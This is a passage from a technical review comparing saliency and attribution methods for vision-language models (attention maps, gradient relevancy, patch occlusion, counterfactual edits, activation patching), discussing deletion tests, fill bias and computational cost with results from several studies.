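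The sign of the correlation depends on the dataset, so the negative correlation is evidently not a fixed property of the model. On VinDr-CXR, a second collection of X-rays, the three MedGemma versions had correlations between +0.053 and +0.061, which means attention still didn't track occlusion closely. Results from hiding regions can also change between datasets. CheXagent, a VLM built for chest X-rays, doesn't expose the attention weights needed for a map, so the researchers covered the whole box and compared the effect with that of covering a random region of the same size. Covering the box reduced the margin by 0.038 more than covering the random region on PadChest, with a confidence interval that included zero, and by 0.568 more on VinDr-CXR. Blurring the box instead of greying it out raised the VinDr-CXR figure to 0.692, so the effect there did not depend on the opaque grey square.

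Radiologists' boxes are an imperfect guide even to which heatmaps radiologists prefer. The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* describes a study at IIIT Hyderabad in which heatmaps from the model MAIRA-2 overlapped more with regions marked by radiologists than MedGemma's did, but two radiologists rated MedGemma's heatmaps higher. The researchers suggest that a broader heatmap can be more useful because doctors also examine the area around an abnormality.

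### Pointing and deletion on photographs

*AnswerMap*, published in September 2026, compares more kinds of map on ordinary photographs. It uses two tests that don't need boxes drawn by people. The main results are for Qwen3-VL-4B.

Both tests appeared earlier as checks on the occlusion map. For the agreement test, which looks up the map's value at the point the model gives for a described object, the researchers use two scores:

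- AUC is the probability that the map ranks the cell containing the point above a random cell. Chance is 0.5.
- NSS is the number of standard deviations by which the map's value at the point exceeds the map's average. Chance is 0.

The deletion test measures how many correct answers change when the map's eight highest-valued cells are greyed out. The agreement scores below come from RefCOCOg, a set of photographs with descriptions of objects.

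| Map | AUC | NSS | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.824 | 1.36 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 1.04 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient relevancy | 0.656 | 0.33 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Token activation map | 0.693 | 0.77 | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | −0.22 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | −0.15 | 18.3% | 4.2% |
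| Attention rollout | 0.457 | −0.16 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random | 0.486 | −0.05 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Gradient relevancy does much better here than the X-ray audit suggests. It clearly trails occlusion on TextVQA, but on GQA the gap is 1.1 points, smaller than the standard error of about 1.4 points on each rate with 800 questions. Occlusion's lead on GQA is larger for questions whose answer isn't yes or no (19.2% against 15.3%). Attention comes last among the read-outs, and on GQA deleting its top cells changed fewer answers than deleting random cells.

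Occlusion and relevancy could have chosen different cells despite the near tie in these rates, since each could have changed a different 17 or 18% of the answers. To settle this, the researchers would have to report how many of the eight cells, or how many of the changed answers, the two maps had in common.

Neither occlusion nor relevancy is ahead on every agreement score. They are level on AUC, but occlusion is far ahead on NSS, because a few sharp peaks can raise NSS much more than AUC. Suppose an 8-by-8 map has one bright cell and 63 dark ones. Its NSS for an image is 7.9 if the model points at the bright cell and −0.1 if it points anywhere else. If maps like this hit the right cell in 15% of images, their average NSS would be about 1.1, but their AUC would be only 0.57. Occlusion maps may look somewhat like this, with large effects in a few cells and noise elsewhere. Relevancy is ahead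 on a third measure, the correlation between the coordinates of the model's point and those of the map's centre of mass (0.71, against 0.50 for occlusion).

#### Was attention tested fairly?

The researchers chose the "best" attention layer by testing all 36 layers on 200 of the same photographs. Its coordinate correlation is higher than the last layer's (0.22 against −0.04) but its AUC is lower, so they seem to have selected it by correlation. Another layer might therefore have scored better on AUC or on deletion. They also tried picking attention heads separately for each image, without labelled examples, and the resulting maps were no better than noise.

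Selection with labelled examples can work much better, as Liu, Chen and colleagues found for the layers of Qwen2.5-VL. In Park and colleagues' example maps, attention concentrates on the described object even when averaged over all heads. Switching off the heads they had identified as important removed this concentration and moved the model's predicted box to the wrong place. Their results may differ from *AnswerMap*'s partly because they read the attention weights while the model writes the coordinates, whereas *AnswerMap*'s attention baselines don't use the answer. Park and colleagues' maps are illustrations, so they don't show how often attention concentrates on the right object.

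The deletion results are similar across models. On TextVQA, deleting the top cells of the occlusion map changed 50.3% of answers for Qwen3-VL-8B, 45.0% for Qwen3-VL-30B and 50.0% for InternVL3.5-8B, compared with 7–10% for random cells. The agreement results are less stable, since attention agreed with the model's pointing on Qwen3-VL-8B but not on the 4B model from the same family. Attention was the strongest baseline on the 8B model, with an AUC of 0.634 and an NSS of 0.33. *AnswerMap* lists only the strongest baseline run on each model, so occlusion either scored unusually low on the 8B model or was not included in that test.

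### Deletion and insertion scores for gradient maps

Xing and colleagues compared their gradient-optimised mask with three read-outs, on questions where the answer clearly depended on the image. The read-outs were Grad-CAM, gradient relevancy and iterated integrated attributions (IIA), which extends integrated gradients to the network's internal layers. They rescaled the areas so that the original image scores 1 and the fully blurred image scores 0. These are the results on MMVP, with the difference between the two areas added in the last column:

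| Model | Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Grad-CAM | 0.679 | 0.441 | −0.238 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Gradient relevancy | 0.778 | 0.418 | −0.360 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | IIA | 0.401 | 0.805 | +0.404 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Optimised mask | 0.366 | 0.811 | +0.445 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Grad-CAM | 0.341 | 0.501 | +0.160 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Gradient relevancy | 0.528 | 0.589 | +0.061 |
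| LLaVA-OneVision | IIA | 0.576 | 0.551 | −0.025 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Optimised mask | 0.305 | 0.778 | +0.473 |
| Cambrian | Grad-CAM | 0.416 | 0.513 | +0.097 |
| Cambrian | Optimised mask | 0.375 | 0.657 | +0.282 |

The table has no row for a random order, but its expected difference in the last column would be zero if both tests use the same fill. In that case, removing the bottom 30% of a ranking leaves the same picture as restoring the top 70%, so reversing the ranking swaps its two areas and flips the sign of their difference. A random order is as likely as its reverse, so these differences cancel on average.

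By this measure, Grad-CAM and gradient relevancy did worse than random on LLaVA-1.5 on all four datasets tested. If the deletion and insertion tests used the same fill, a reversed relevancy map would have had a deletion area of 0.418 and an insertion area of 0.778, close to the optimised mask. A map that consistently ranks regions in reverse still contains information about which ones are decisive, so there must be a systematic error in either the method or its adaptation to this model. IIA did almost as well as the mask on LLaVA-1.5 but no better than random on LLaVA-OneVision.

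Small implementation choices can change the results substantially. *AnswerMap* reports an AUC of 0.656 for relevancy propagated through all the layers and 0.420 for relevancy from the last block alone. A finding that "gradient maps" agree or disagree with ablation therefore applies to one version of one method on one model, and anyone using the method on a new model should test the agreement again.

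### Whether attention predicts correct answers

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a sharply focused attention map is a sign that the model's answer is right, and reports that attention has almost no correlation with correctness. This result doesn't show whether attention maps find the same regions as ablation.

They tested LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL and summarised each attention map in two numbers. One is the spatial entropy,

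H = −Σ m_i log m_i,

where m_i is the share of the attention that falls on patch i. Entropy is low when a few patches get most of the attention. The other number counts the separate bright areas beyond the first. Across 3,090 examples, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of extra areas. A classifier trained on 11 such features, with access to the correct labels, was right only 52–55% of the time.

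Neither number measures where the attention falls. A map with all its weight on the bus sign has the same entropy as one with all its weight on the tree, so these correlations could be zero even if attention always found the decisive region. If a model misreads the 47 as 41, attention and occlusion can both correctly highlight the sign even though the answer is wrong. Mann and colleagues give an example in which PaliGemma focuses on a single area and wrongly answers "No" to "Is the dog wearing a collar?" Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, that objects a model invents get as much attention in the middle-to-late layers as objects that are really there.

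These results are a good reason not to treat a focused heatmap as a sign that an answer is trustworthy. To judge trustworthiness, Mann and colleagues recommend training a simple classifier on the model's hidden states. On questions about whether an object is present, the classifier's AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was 0.956 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.971 for Qwen2-VL, but only 0.738 for PaliGemma. An ablation map has no obvious advantage over an attention map here, because both show where the evidence is, not whether the model read it correctly.

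In one of their experiments, hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma, so those patches contained information the models needed. But these drops are relative to the intact image, and hiding a random 30% might also have lowered accuracy. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports the same pattern on the same three models, including the same 52–55% result, so it adds little independent support.

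### Do deletion tests favour methods built on deletion?

Supporters of read-outs can reasonably object that a deletion test favors occlusion, because the test repeats the procedure that produced the occlusion map, but with several cells at once.

The objection is strongest against Xing and colleagues' comparison, because their software optimises the mask for almost the same quantities that the deletion and insertion tests measure. The mask's lead shows that the optimisation worked, but it is weak evidence that the other maps are less faithful. The comparison also omits single-patch occlusion, so it can't show how ordinary patch ablation would have done.

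*AnswerMap*'s deletion results are harder to dismiss in this way. Gradient relevancy doesn't hide any cells, yet deleting its top cells changed more than four times as many TextVQA answers as deleting random cells. The AnswerMap method shows the model one strip at a time instead of hiding cells, and it did at least as well as occlusion on all four models, so a map evidently doesn't have to come from deletion to pass a deletion test. Blurring the top cells instead of filling them with grey gave almost the same results, so the shared grey fill doesn't explain them either.

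Some defenders of ablation might accept the objection but say that it doesn't matter. If an auditor wants to know which part of the image would have to disappear for the answer to change, then hiding parts of the image is the right measurement, and a read-out that predicts the result less well is a worse map for that purpose. This reply seems right for that auditor, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the model relied on in the intact photograph, because the model's reaction to missing pixels could distort the map and the test in the same way.

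*AnswerMap* gives a hint of such a reaction in TextVQA questions that Qwen3-VL-4B still answered correctly with the whole image deleted. Deleting only the top eight cells of the AnswerMap map changed 22.0% of those answers, compared with 2.4% for random cells. Damaging evidence the model didn't need could still lead it to a wrong answer, perhaps because a partly covered word looks like another word. Among questions that did need the image, deleting the top cells changed 57.4% of answers, so most of those changes probably reflect real dependence.

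The agreement test avoids the problem because the experimenter hides nothing while the model points. In that test, occlusion no longer beats gradient relevancy on AUC, but it still does on NSS. However, a model can point accurately at a bus sign and still answer the question about the 47 from patterns learned in training rather than from the sign.

Using occlusion as the reference also penalises read-outs that correctly mark redundant evidence, such as the two bus signs that single-patch occlusion misses. Such redundancy may be common. *AnswerMap* cites Song and colleagues' *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* (2026) as finding that attention's faithfulness varies between inputs, and that often no attended region is necessary on its own. In those cases, the experimenter would have to hide the attended regions together before concluding that attention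 was wrong.

### Tests in which the decisive region is known

A better test would add the evidence to the image. The experimenter starts with a photograph of a bus stop that contains no number, and the model answers "No" to the question about the 47. They paste a small sign with the number 47 at a random position and keep the photograph if the answer changes to "Yes". The pasted pixels must have caused the change, because nothing else differs between the two pictures. A faithful map of the second picture should rank the pasted patches at or near the top. None of the comparisons above does this with both a read-out and an ablation map.

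Planting evidence has its own biases. A pasted sign with hard edges may attract attention just because it looks out of place, which would make the attention map seem more accurate than it is. Ablation would have an unfair advantage if the experimenter covered the sign with the original pixels, because this restores the original picture exactly and the answer has to change back. Covering it with grey or blur would be fairer. Patches outside the sign may also matter, for example if the model uses a number only when it appears on a pole, so a map shouldn't be penalized for highlighting the pole as well.

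Some existing experiments have pictures suitable for comparing the maps. Du and colleagues used photographs with one recoloured object, but they were studying layers of the model rather than comparing maps. Ortu and colleagues used contradictory pictures, such as a wolf howling at the sun, that are close to what the comparison needs, but they made no occlusion maps.

A weaker alternative is to use questions about a small detail whose position the dataset records. The V* benchmark has such questions, and *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) checks on 100 of its images whether the image token with the most attention lies inside the target box. In the full-attention layers of one model, it did on only 8–17% of them. Because many tokens with unusually high attention are sinks, the researchers tried removing every token with more than 10 or 100 times its even share. This worked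 less well in models based on Qwen3, because 25–86% of the removed tokens were inside the target box. A reader therefore can't tell from brightness alone whether a spot on an attention map is a sink or evidence.

Until someone publishes a test with planted evidence, an auditor with access to the weights can run one on their own model. With 100 usable photographs, recording the answers before and after pasting in a sign takes 200 forward passes, and the second set also provides the attention maps. Making 8-by-8 occlusion maps of the photographs with the sign adds 6,400 passes. If the attention maps rank the sign about as highly as the occlusion maps do, the auditor has some reason to rely on attention for similar questions about similar images.

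## Does hiding a patch measure what the model used?

Covering the number on the bus sign with a grey square removes the number and adds a grey square. Both changes affect the answer score, but the causal map attributes the whole effect to the number. This is the main objection to patch ablation, and it also applies to the deletion test, which covers regions in the same way.

Let s(V) be the score on the full image and s_fill the score with the region covered. Now imagine a third picture, an ordinary-looking photograph that simply lacks the evidence in that region, and call its score s°. Then

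s(V) − s_fill = [s(V) − s°] + [s° − s_fill].

Hiding a patch removes evidence, but the fill that replaces it also affects the model's output, and the experimenter observes only the sum of the two effects. Suppose the margin for "Yes" is 3.0 on the full photograph, 0.2 on a natural photograph of a bare pole, and −0.6 with a grey square over the sign. The map shows an effect of 3.6, of which 2.8 comes from the lost evidence and 0.8 from the square. If a grey square over empty sky also lowers the margin by 0.5, the map shows an effect there too, although the sky holds no evidence.

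### How a fill changes the picture

A grey square used to hide a patch has straight edges and a uniform surface, like a window, a screen or a blank sign. If the question is "How many signs are there?", a square on a wall could raise the count. A square can also make the remaining evidence misleading. Covering the 4 in 47 leaves a readable 7, so a model asked which bus stops here may confidently answer "7". Air looks black on an X-ray, so a black square over the lung is not neutral either.

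Blurring a patch avoids hard edges but may leave evidence visible. A blur strong enough to erase small digits still leaves the colour and outline of a bus that fills half the picture. The measured effect is then too small, because the model can still use part of what the experimenter meant to hide.

### Missingness bias in image classifiers

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly classifiers react to fills. They blacked out 16-pixel squares in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network. As they removed more squares, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a photograph with a grid of black squares looks a little like. When a quarter of the image was covered, most of the changed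 predictions had little to do with the original picture.

The bias also affected maps. Jain and colleagues made maps with LIME, which hides random sets of squares and fits a weighted sum to the scores. They repeated this with eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, the top squares under different colours agreed little more than random selections would. They then hid the top-ranked squares from four maps: one from the same network, one from a copy trained from a different random start, one from a different kind of network, and one ranked at random. ResNet-50's prediction changed at about the same rate for all four, so a deletion test on this network couldn't distinguish a good map from a random one.

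Other solid colours and random noise gave similar results. Blur reduced the bias but did not remove it. Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the subjects of photographs they had blurred completely.

These were classifiers, so the size of the bias doesn't carry over directly to VLMs. Most VLMs use a vision transformer as their encoder, and the transformer in this study reacted less than ResNet-50 even to black pixels. Experiments on current VLMs also suggest, indirectly, that they react less to the mask itself. In *AnswerMap*'s deletion test, greying out random cells changed far fewer answers than greying out the top cells of the occlusion map. If Qwen3-VL-4B reacted to squares as ResNet-50 did, the two rates would be close. In the chest radiography study, most answers also stayed the same when the mask was placed away from the marked finding.

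However, these experiments count changed answers, which is a coarse measure. A reaction that shifts the margin by 0.3 will rarely change an answer, but it can easily exceed the real effect of a single patch. The bias therefore seems to be a small problem for the brightest regions of a VLM's map but a serious one for the faint regions.

### Ways to reduce the reaction

#### Comparing fills

The simplest precaution is to repeat the ablation with another fill. If an effect appears with grey and disappears with blur, either the grey square caused it or the blur left the evidence readable. The experimenter can look at the blurred region to judge which is more likely. *AnswerMap* got almost the same rates with both fills, and the chest X-ray audit's negative result also held across fills. Agreement between fills rules out an effect specific to one colour, but the model could still be reacting to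 something all the fills share, such as not matching their surroundings.

#### Hiding only a little

A small mask leaves more of the original photograph in place. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, restrict their main deletion and insertion comparison to the top 10%, 20% and 30% of pixels. Their concern is that with large masks, the strangeness of the image or the saturation of the score may dominate the result. They justify this with a first-order approximation: for a small change δ to the image I,

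s(I + δ) ≈ s(I) + ⟨∇s(I), δ⟩,

where the last term adds up each pixel's change multiplied by its gradient.

The approximation supports the protocol only loosely. It holds when every pixel changes slightly, but deletion replaces some pixels completely. If the approximation held exactly, deletion would provide no information beyond the gradient. Also, 10% of a 576-patch image is about 58 patches, far more than the four that make up the bus sign.

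Still, the amount removed affects the comparison. Liang and colleagues compared the token activation map with their refinement of it. On Qwen2-VL-2B, deleting the top 10% lowered the log-probability of the target word by 1.21 with the refined map and 0.94 with the original, a lead of 28%. At 30% the figures were 2.40 and 2.18, a lead of 10%. The lead also shrank on the other three models tested, but the refined map stayed ahead at every percentage tested. Results at small percentages therefore seem more useful for judging how far apart two maps are than for deciding which is better. The comparison doesn't include a random ranking, so it doesn't show how much of each drop came from the fill.

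#### Dropping patches instead of painting them

A transformer processes a set of tokens, so an experimenter can remove some without replacing them. Jain and colleagues removed patches after the network had divided the image and marked each patch's position, but before any attention layer, so the remaining patches kept their positions. The transformer then kept most of its predictions or changed them to related classes, and its own LIME map did better than the other three in the deletion test. The researchers also trained a second transformer on images with half the patches missing. It behaved much like the ordinary one, which suggests that missing patches didn't disrupt the ordinary transformer much.

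Dropping patches is harder in a VLM. The experimenter has to remove them before the encoder's first attention layer, because after that layer each token already contains information from its neighbours. Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of vectors, so the experimenter would have to drop whole blocks. LLaVA-1.5 turns every image into 576 tokens, and dropping four would leave 572, a number its language model wasn't trained on. Dropping patches also requires access to the model's code, so it can't replace covering pixels on a commercial system.

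#### Generating the background

An image generator can remove an object and paint a plausible background where it was. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, use this to measure how much each object matters to a model's description of a scene. They call the method Counterfactual Semantic Saliency:

1. GPT-4o lists the objects in a photograph, leaving out background such as sky and walls.
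2. SAM3, a segmentation model, outlines each object. The researchers discard outlines that cover more than 30% of the image.
3. Nano Banana 2, an image generator, removes one object at a time, and people check that it has gone.
4. The VLM describes the original and each edited picture five times.
5. A language model converts the descriptions to vectors, and the object's score is one minus the average cosine similarity between the two sets.

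Removing an object that the model hardly mentions should leave the descriptions similar and give a low score. The score won't be zero even if the edit changes nothing, because five descriptions of the same picture also differ from one another. Comparing two sets of descriptions of the original picture would measure this baseline.

Wen and colleagues applied the method to 307 scenes with 1,306 edited versions and to 19 VLMs. They collected 16,603 usable descriptions from 227 people, none of whom saw two versions of the same scene. The models agreed with the human reference group on the most important object in 57–65% of scenes, while a second group of people agreed with it in 73%. Choosing at random would give about 25% agreement, since each scene had three to six candidates. Large and central objects affected the models' descriptions more than people's, while the presence of a person affected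 the models' descriptions less.

These results compare models with people, so they don't directly show that generated backgrounds give more faithful maps than grey squares. The researchers report checks indicating that editing artefacts don't explain the gap. But a generator can alter more than the experimenter intends. In one of their illustrations, a pink LED light disappears along with the television, so the television's score includes the light's effect. At the bus stop, the generator might remove the sign and leave a bare pole, remove both, or paint a different sign. The score would measure a different change in each case, even though all three images look natural. The method also can't map part of an object or a large region, and it needs one generated image per object.

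### Counterfactual edits on chest X-rays

*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* uses generated edits to build a test for maps. It starts with 6,170 yes/no questions about findings that radiologists had marked with boxes, and six VLMs. For each model, the researchers kept a question only if it passed three checks:

- The model answers correctly on the original X-ray.
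- Its answer changes when RadEdit, an image editor for X-rays, replaces the contents of the box with tissue that lacks the finding.
- Its answer stays the same after two edits to the area outside the box.

The boxed region is then necessary for the answer, and the evidence for this comes from realistic edits rather than from squares.

In the direct-answer setting, only 1,880 of the 37,020 combinations of model and question (about 5%) passed all three checks. Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the questions from one dataset correctly, but only 3% of that dataset's questions passed. Every question was about a finding that was present, so a model that always answered "Yes" would have been right on all of them without using the image. Other questions may have failed because the editor left traces of the finding, or because the evidence lay partly outside the box.

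The researchers then tested 11 existing methods and their own, MedFocus, on the remaining questions. They scored each map by its IoU, which is the area of overlap between the map's highlighted region and the radiologist's box, divided by the total area they cover together. The highlighted region depends on a brightness threshold, so they also tuned the threshold for some methods on separate questions.

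| Method | IoU, fixed threshold | IoU, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One attention head | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 13.2% | 26.4% |
| Occlusion | 20.4% | 25.8% |
| MedFocus | 37.9% | no threshold needed |

Occlusion's lead over the two read-outs disappears after tuning. But this version of occlusion was fairly weak, because it used black squares 8 pixels wide on images 224 pixels wide, so each square hid very little of the image.

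MedFocus blacks out whole anatomical regions, such as a lung or the heart, and selects the region or pair of regions that most reduces the probability of the model's original answer. Its lead is largest on ImaGenome, where its IoU is 54% against 22% for occlusion at the fixed threshold, but it has an advantage there because it uses that dataset's own list of anatomical regions. On VinDr-CXR it leads by only 14.9% to 13.6%.

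The study also compared fills within MedFocus. Blacking out each region's bounding box gave an IoU of 37.9%, while replacing its contents with RadEdit gave 32.3%. On a smaller set of questions, black boxes scored 45.6%, healthy tissue 41.1% and a different disease 32.2%. The black boxes' lead is surprising because RadEdit's edits had determined which questions entered the test. Perhaps a black box removes the evidence more completely. The result supports simple masking as a way to locate evidence, but it doesn't show that the measured effect is the right size.

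As a control, the researchers blacked out a box of the same size on the opposite side of the image. The original answer's probability averaged 0.57 with the control box blacked out and 0.22 with the selected region blacked out. But MedFocus selected that region because blacking it out lowered the probability most, so some of this difference comes from the selection. It would be fairer to choose the region with one fill and measure its effect with another.

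### Information spreads between tokens

Even a perfect fill leaves a second problem. As the model processes the image, the token at a patch's position stops corresponding exactly to that patch. The encoder mixes information between neighbouring tokens, which is why Neo and colleagues did far more damage when they replaced an object's neighbouring tokens as well as its own. The language model then passes some of the information to the question's tokens and the final position.

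Where the experimenter intervenes therefore determines what the result means:

| Intervention | What it removes | What may still carry the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the sign's pixels | The sign, before any processing | Other regions that show the number |
| Replace the sign's visual tokens after the encoder | What the encoder stored at those positions | Neighbouring tokens |
| Replace the same tokens at a late layer of the language model | What those positions still hold | Neighbouring tokens, question tokens and the final position |

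Suppose the token for "47" in the question receives the sign's content at layer 15. Replacing the sign's visual tokens at layer 25 would then leave the answer unchanged, even though covering the sign's pixels would reverse it. The late replacement shows that the model no longer needed those tokens by layer 25, not that the sign was irrelevant to the answer.

The two activation-patching studies described earlier differ in the same way. *Arbitration Failure* copied the states at every token position in a layer, including any image information already in the text tokens, so the experiment can't trace its effect to particular patches. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow* copied only the image tokens' states. At a late layer, this could miss information that has already moved to the text tokens, so a small effect there might mean only that the transfer has finished.

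Covering pixels is the most direct of these interventions for finding which part of the photograph decided the answer. Editing tokens or later states is better for finding where the model stores the evidence and when it reads it.

### Intervening on internal states

Some researchers nevertheless map the image by changing the model's internal states and measuring the result. This rival to patch ablation is also causal, but it leaves the original picture's pixels intact.

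#### Moving one patch into a blank image

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, developed such a method for vision transformers that classify images. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the photograph and save the internal states at every layer.
2. Do the same for a blank white image.
3. For one patch, insert the photograph's states for that patch and its eight neighbours into the blank image's run, from the first layer to about two-thirds of the way through the network.
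4. Let the model finish, and use the score of the original class as the patch's value.

The map therefore measures a kind of sufficiency. It resembles showing one patch on a blank canvas, except that the inserted states come from the full photograph and so already contain information from the patch's surroundings. The cut-off matters because the way information spreads between patches changes across layers. In CLIP, the researchers found that patches of the same object attended to one another most strongly around the middle layers, and that attention from the object to the background increased later. Inserting a patch's state without those of its neighbours gave the worst maps.

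The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area on ImageNet, in percentage points, where higher is better. The third column shows the best of the ten competing methods for each model.

| Model | Activation patching | Best competing map | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 30.8 | 22.8 | 16.3 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.5 | 31.0 | 23.3 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 37.0 | 28.5 | 18.5 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.3 | 35.8 | 12.8 |

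The method leads on three of the four models in the insertion and deletion tests. These tests change pixels, whereas the maps come from internal states, so the lead doesn't come from testing the method on its own procedure. The result still depends on how the models react to the tests' fills. The colour of the blank image made little difference to the scores.

The method also needs little computation. A classifier of this type reads its answer from one token, so the software can add a copy of that token for every patch and compute all the patch scores in a single, longer pass. Each photograph therefore needs two passes, the ordinary one and the longer one, and the software can reuse the blank image's states for every photograph. The scores are the same as those from running the patches one by one.

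Izadi and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to VLMs that write text. One obstacle is that the question's tokens also take in visual information, so each patch would probably need its own copy of the question as well as of the final position. The method also doesn't fully avoid unnatural inputs, since the researchers acknowledge that no real image puts a network in the state produced by one photographic patch among blank ones. A patch may also be bright because of information it absorbed from elsewhere in the photograph, so the map partly shows where the evidence ended up.

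#### Causal tracing in the vision encoder

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, apply a related method to the vision encoders of VLMs. They run the model on a clean image, on a corrupted copy, and on the corrupted copy with one token's state restored from the clean run. The token's contribution at a given layer is

Γ = (s_patch − s_corr) / (s_clean − s_corr),

the share of the lost score that restoring this one state recovers. If the scores are 0.30 for the clean image, 0.20 for the corrupted one and 0.27 after restoration, Γ is 0.7.

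Kumar S and colleagues then compared each token's contribution with the overlap between its patch and a box around the object named in the text. In CLIP, the correlation over 100 examples was 0.062. In five larger VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5, it was between 0.04 and 0.09 with one kind of corruption and between −0.02 and 0.05 with blur. They conclude that a token can strongly affect the output even when its patch is outside the region the text refers to.

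The measure of overlap makes this conclusion less secure. They use IoU, which is low for any small patch in a large box, even if the patch lies inside it. If the box is the size of 20 patches, a single patch can score at most 1/20, or 0.05. One of their examples of a mismatch is a token with a contribution of 0.718 and an IoU of 0.049, but its patch could lie entirely within the box. They also report influential tokens with no overlap, but these tokens may carry information about the object that they absorbed in earlier layers, so they don't show that the model ignored the object's pixels.

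The results here depend on the type of corruption, much as ablation results depend on the fill. In LLaVA-1.5, the most influential token recovered an average of 95% of the lost score with diffusion noise and 64% with blur. In Qwen2.5, it recovered 54% with noise and 80% with blur. The noise figures also varied widely between runs. Kumar S and colleagues describe their evidence on the larger models as preliminary and plan to test more models and encoders.

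### What controls can and can't settle

Masking an area of the same size elsewhere in the image estimates how the model reacts to squares in general. The control location should resemble the tested region in brightness and detail, because a grey square on empty sky may disturb the model less than one on a busy street. Repeating the test with several fills shows how much the result depends on any one of them. For the bus sign, testing three fills on the sign and on five control locations takes 19 forward passes, including one for the original image. Suppose the sign's effects are 3.6 with grey, 2.9 with blur and 2.7 with a generated background, and the average control effects are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. Subtracting the control effects gives corrected effects of 3.1, 2.8 and 2.5. The sign clearly matters, but the experimenter should report the range from 2.5 to 3.1 rather than a single number.

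Controls can't correct for a reaction that occurs only at the tested location. If covering the 4 makes the sign read "7", no square on the pavement will reproduce that error. The experimenter can look at the covered picture and check the model's new answer, but this is impractical for hundreds of patches.

There is also no single correct way to remove the evidence from the picture. A bare pole, a blank sign and a sign for the number 41 could each lower the margin by a different amount. The right replacement depends on whether the auditor is asking about the digits or the whole sign, so better image generation won't determine which one to use.

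Finally, every ablation result describes how the model handles an altered input. With the sign hidden, the model may get the same answer from a timetable that it did not use when the sign was visible, even though the sign decided the original answer. Detecting this fallback requires hiding both the sign and the timetable.

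## How far the number of inferences can be cut

The number of forward passes is only a rough guide to running time. *AnswerMap* reports measured times for images 512 pixels along the longer side, averaged over 20 examples on one A100 data-centre GPU.

| Map | Forward passes | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, best layer | 1 | 0.07 s | 0.38 s |
| Gradient relevancy | 1, plus 1 backward | 0.18 s | 1.35 s |
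| Attention rollout | 1 | 0.59 s | 1.15 s |
| AnswerMap, 8 by 8 | 16 | 0.41 s | 1.25 s |
| Single-patch occlusion, 8 by 8 | 65 | 1.80 s | 5.90 s |

Occlusion needs 65 times as many passes as an attention map, but it takes only 26 times as long on the 4B model and 16 times as long on the 30B model. One reason is that reading attention weights requires slower attention software. On the 30B model, gradient relevancy takes slightly longer than AnswerMap's 16 passes.

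We can estimate the GPU time for a large audit from these times by assuming that every pass takes as long as an occlusion pass on the 4B model (1.80 / 65 = 0.028 seconds). Single-patch maps for 10,000 images would take 5 GPU-hours. A full greedy ranking of 64 cells needs 2,080 evaluations per image, or about 160 GPU-hours for all 10,000. If the search scores both the shown and the hidden regions, as EAGLE does, each evaluation takes two passes and the total is about 320 GPU-hours.

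One GPU could therefore make all the single-patch maps overnight, which seems affordable for most audits. Combinations are what make patch ablation expensive.

### What changes the sum

If the experimenter rescores a fixed answer, a longer answer makes each pass slower but doesn't add passes. MedGemma represents an X-ray with 256 visual tokens, so appending a 200-token report nearly doubles the tokens in each pass. Regenerating the report under every mask is much slower, because the model has to generate the 200 tokens one at a time.

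In models such as Qwen3-VL, the number of visual tokens grows with the area of the image, so doubling the width and height quadruples it. *AnswerMap* compared its maps at 512 and 1,024 pixels on 300 photographs, and their agreement with the model's pointing hardly changed (an AUC of 0.801 against 0.807). A small image may therefore be enough for locating objects. But if the number on a bus sign becomes unreadable at the lower resolution, the map will explain a different answer from the one the auditor cares about.

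Single-patch ablation is easy to run in batches, because no masked image depends on the result of another. With 64 GPUs, an experimenter could run the model on all 64 masked copies at once. In greedy search, the results of each step determine which images to test next, so extra GPUs shorten the steps but don't reduce their number.

Commercial API vendors usually charge for the image again in every call. At a hypothetical price of $0.002 per call, single-patch maps for 10,000 images would cost $1,300 and one-pass greedy rankings would cost $41,600. Some vendors discount jobs that can wait several hours. This suits single-patch ablation, but a greedy search would have to wait for results at every step.

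### Asking about rows and columns

AnswerMap makes a map of K × K cells from 2K passes:

1. Cut the image into K horizontal strips, and separately into K vertical strips.
2. Show the model one strip by itself and ask whether the thing named in the query is present, with "Yes" or "No" as the answer.
3. Compute p, the probability of "Yes" as a share of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".
4. Repeat this for every strip.
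5. Give each cell the product of the values for its row and column, M(i, j) = p(row i) × p(column j).

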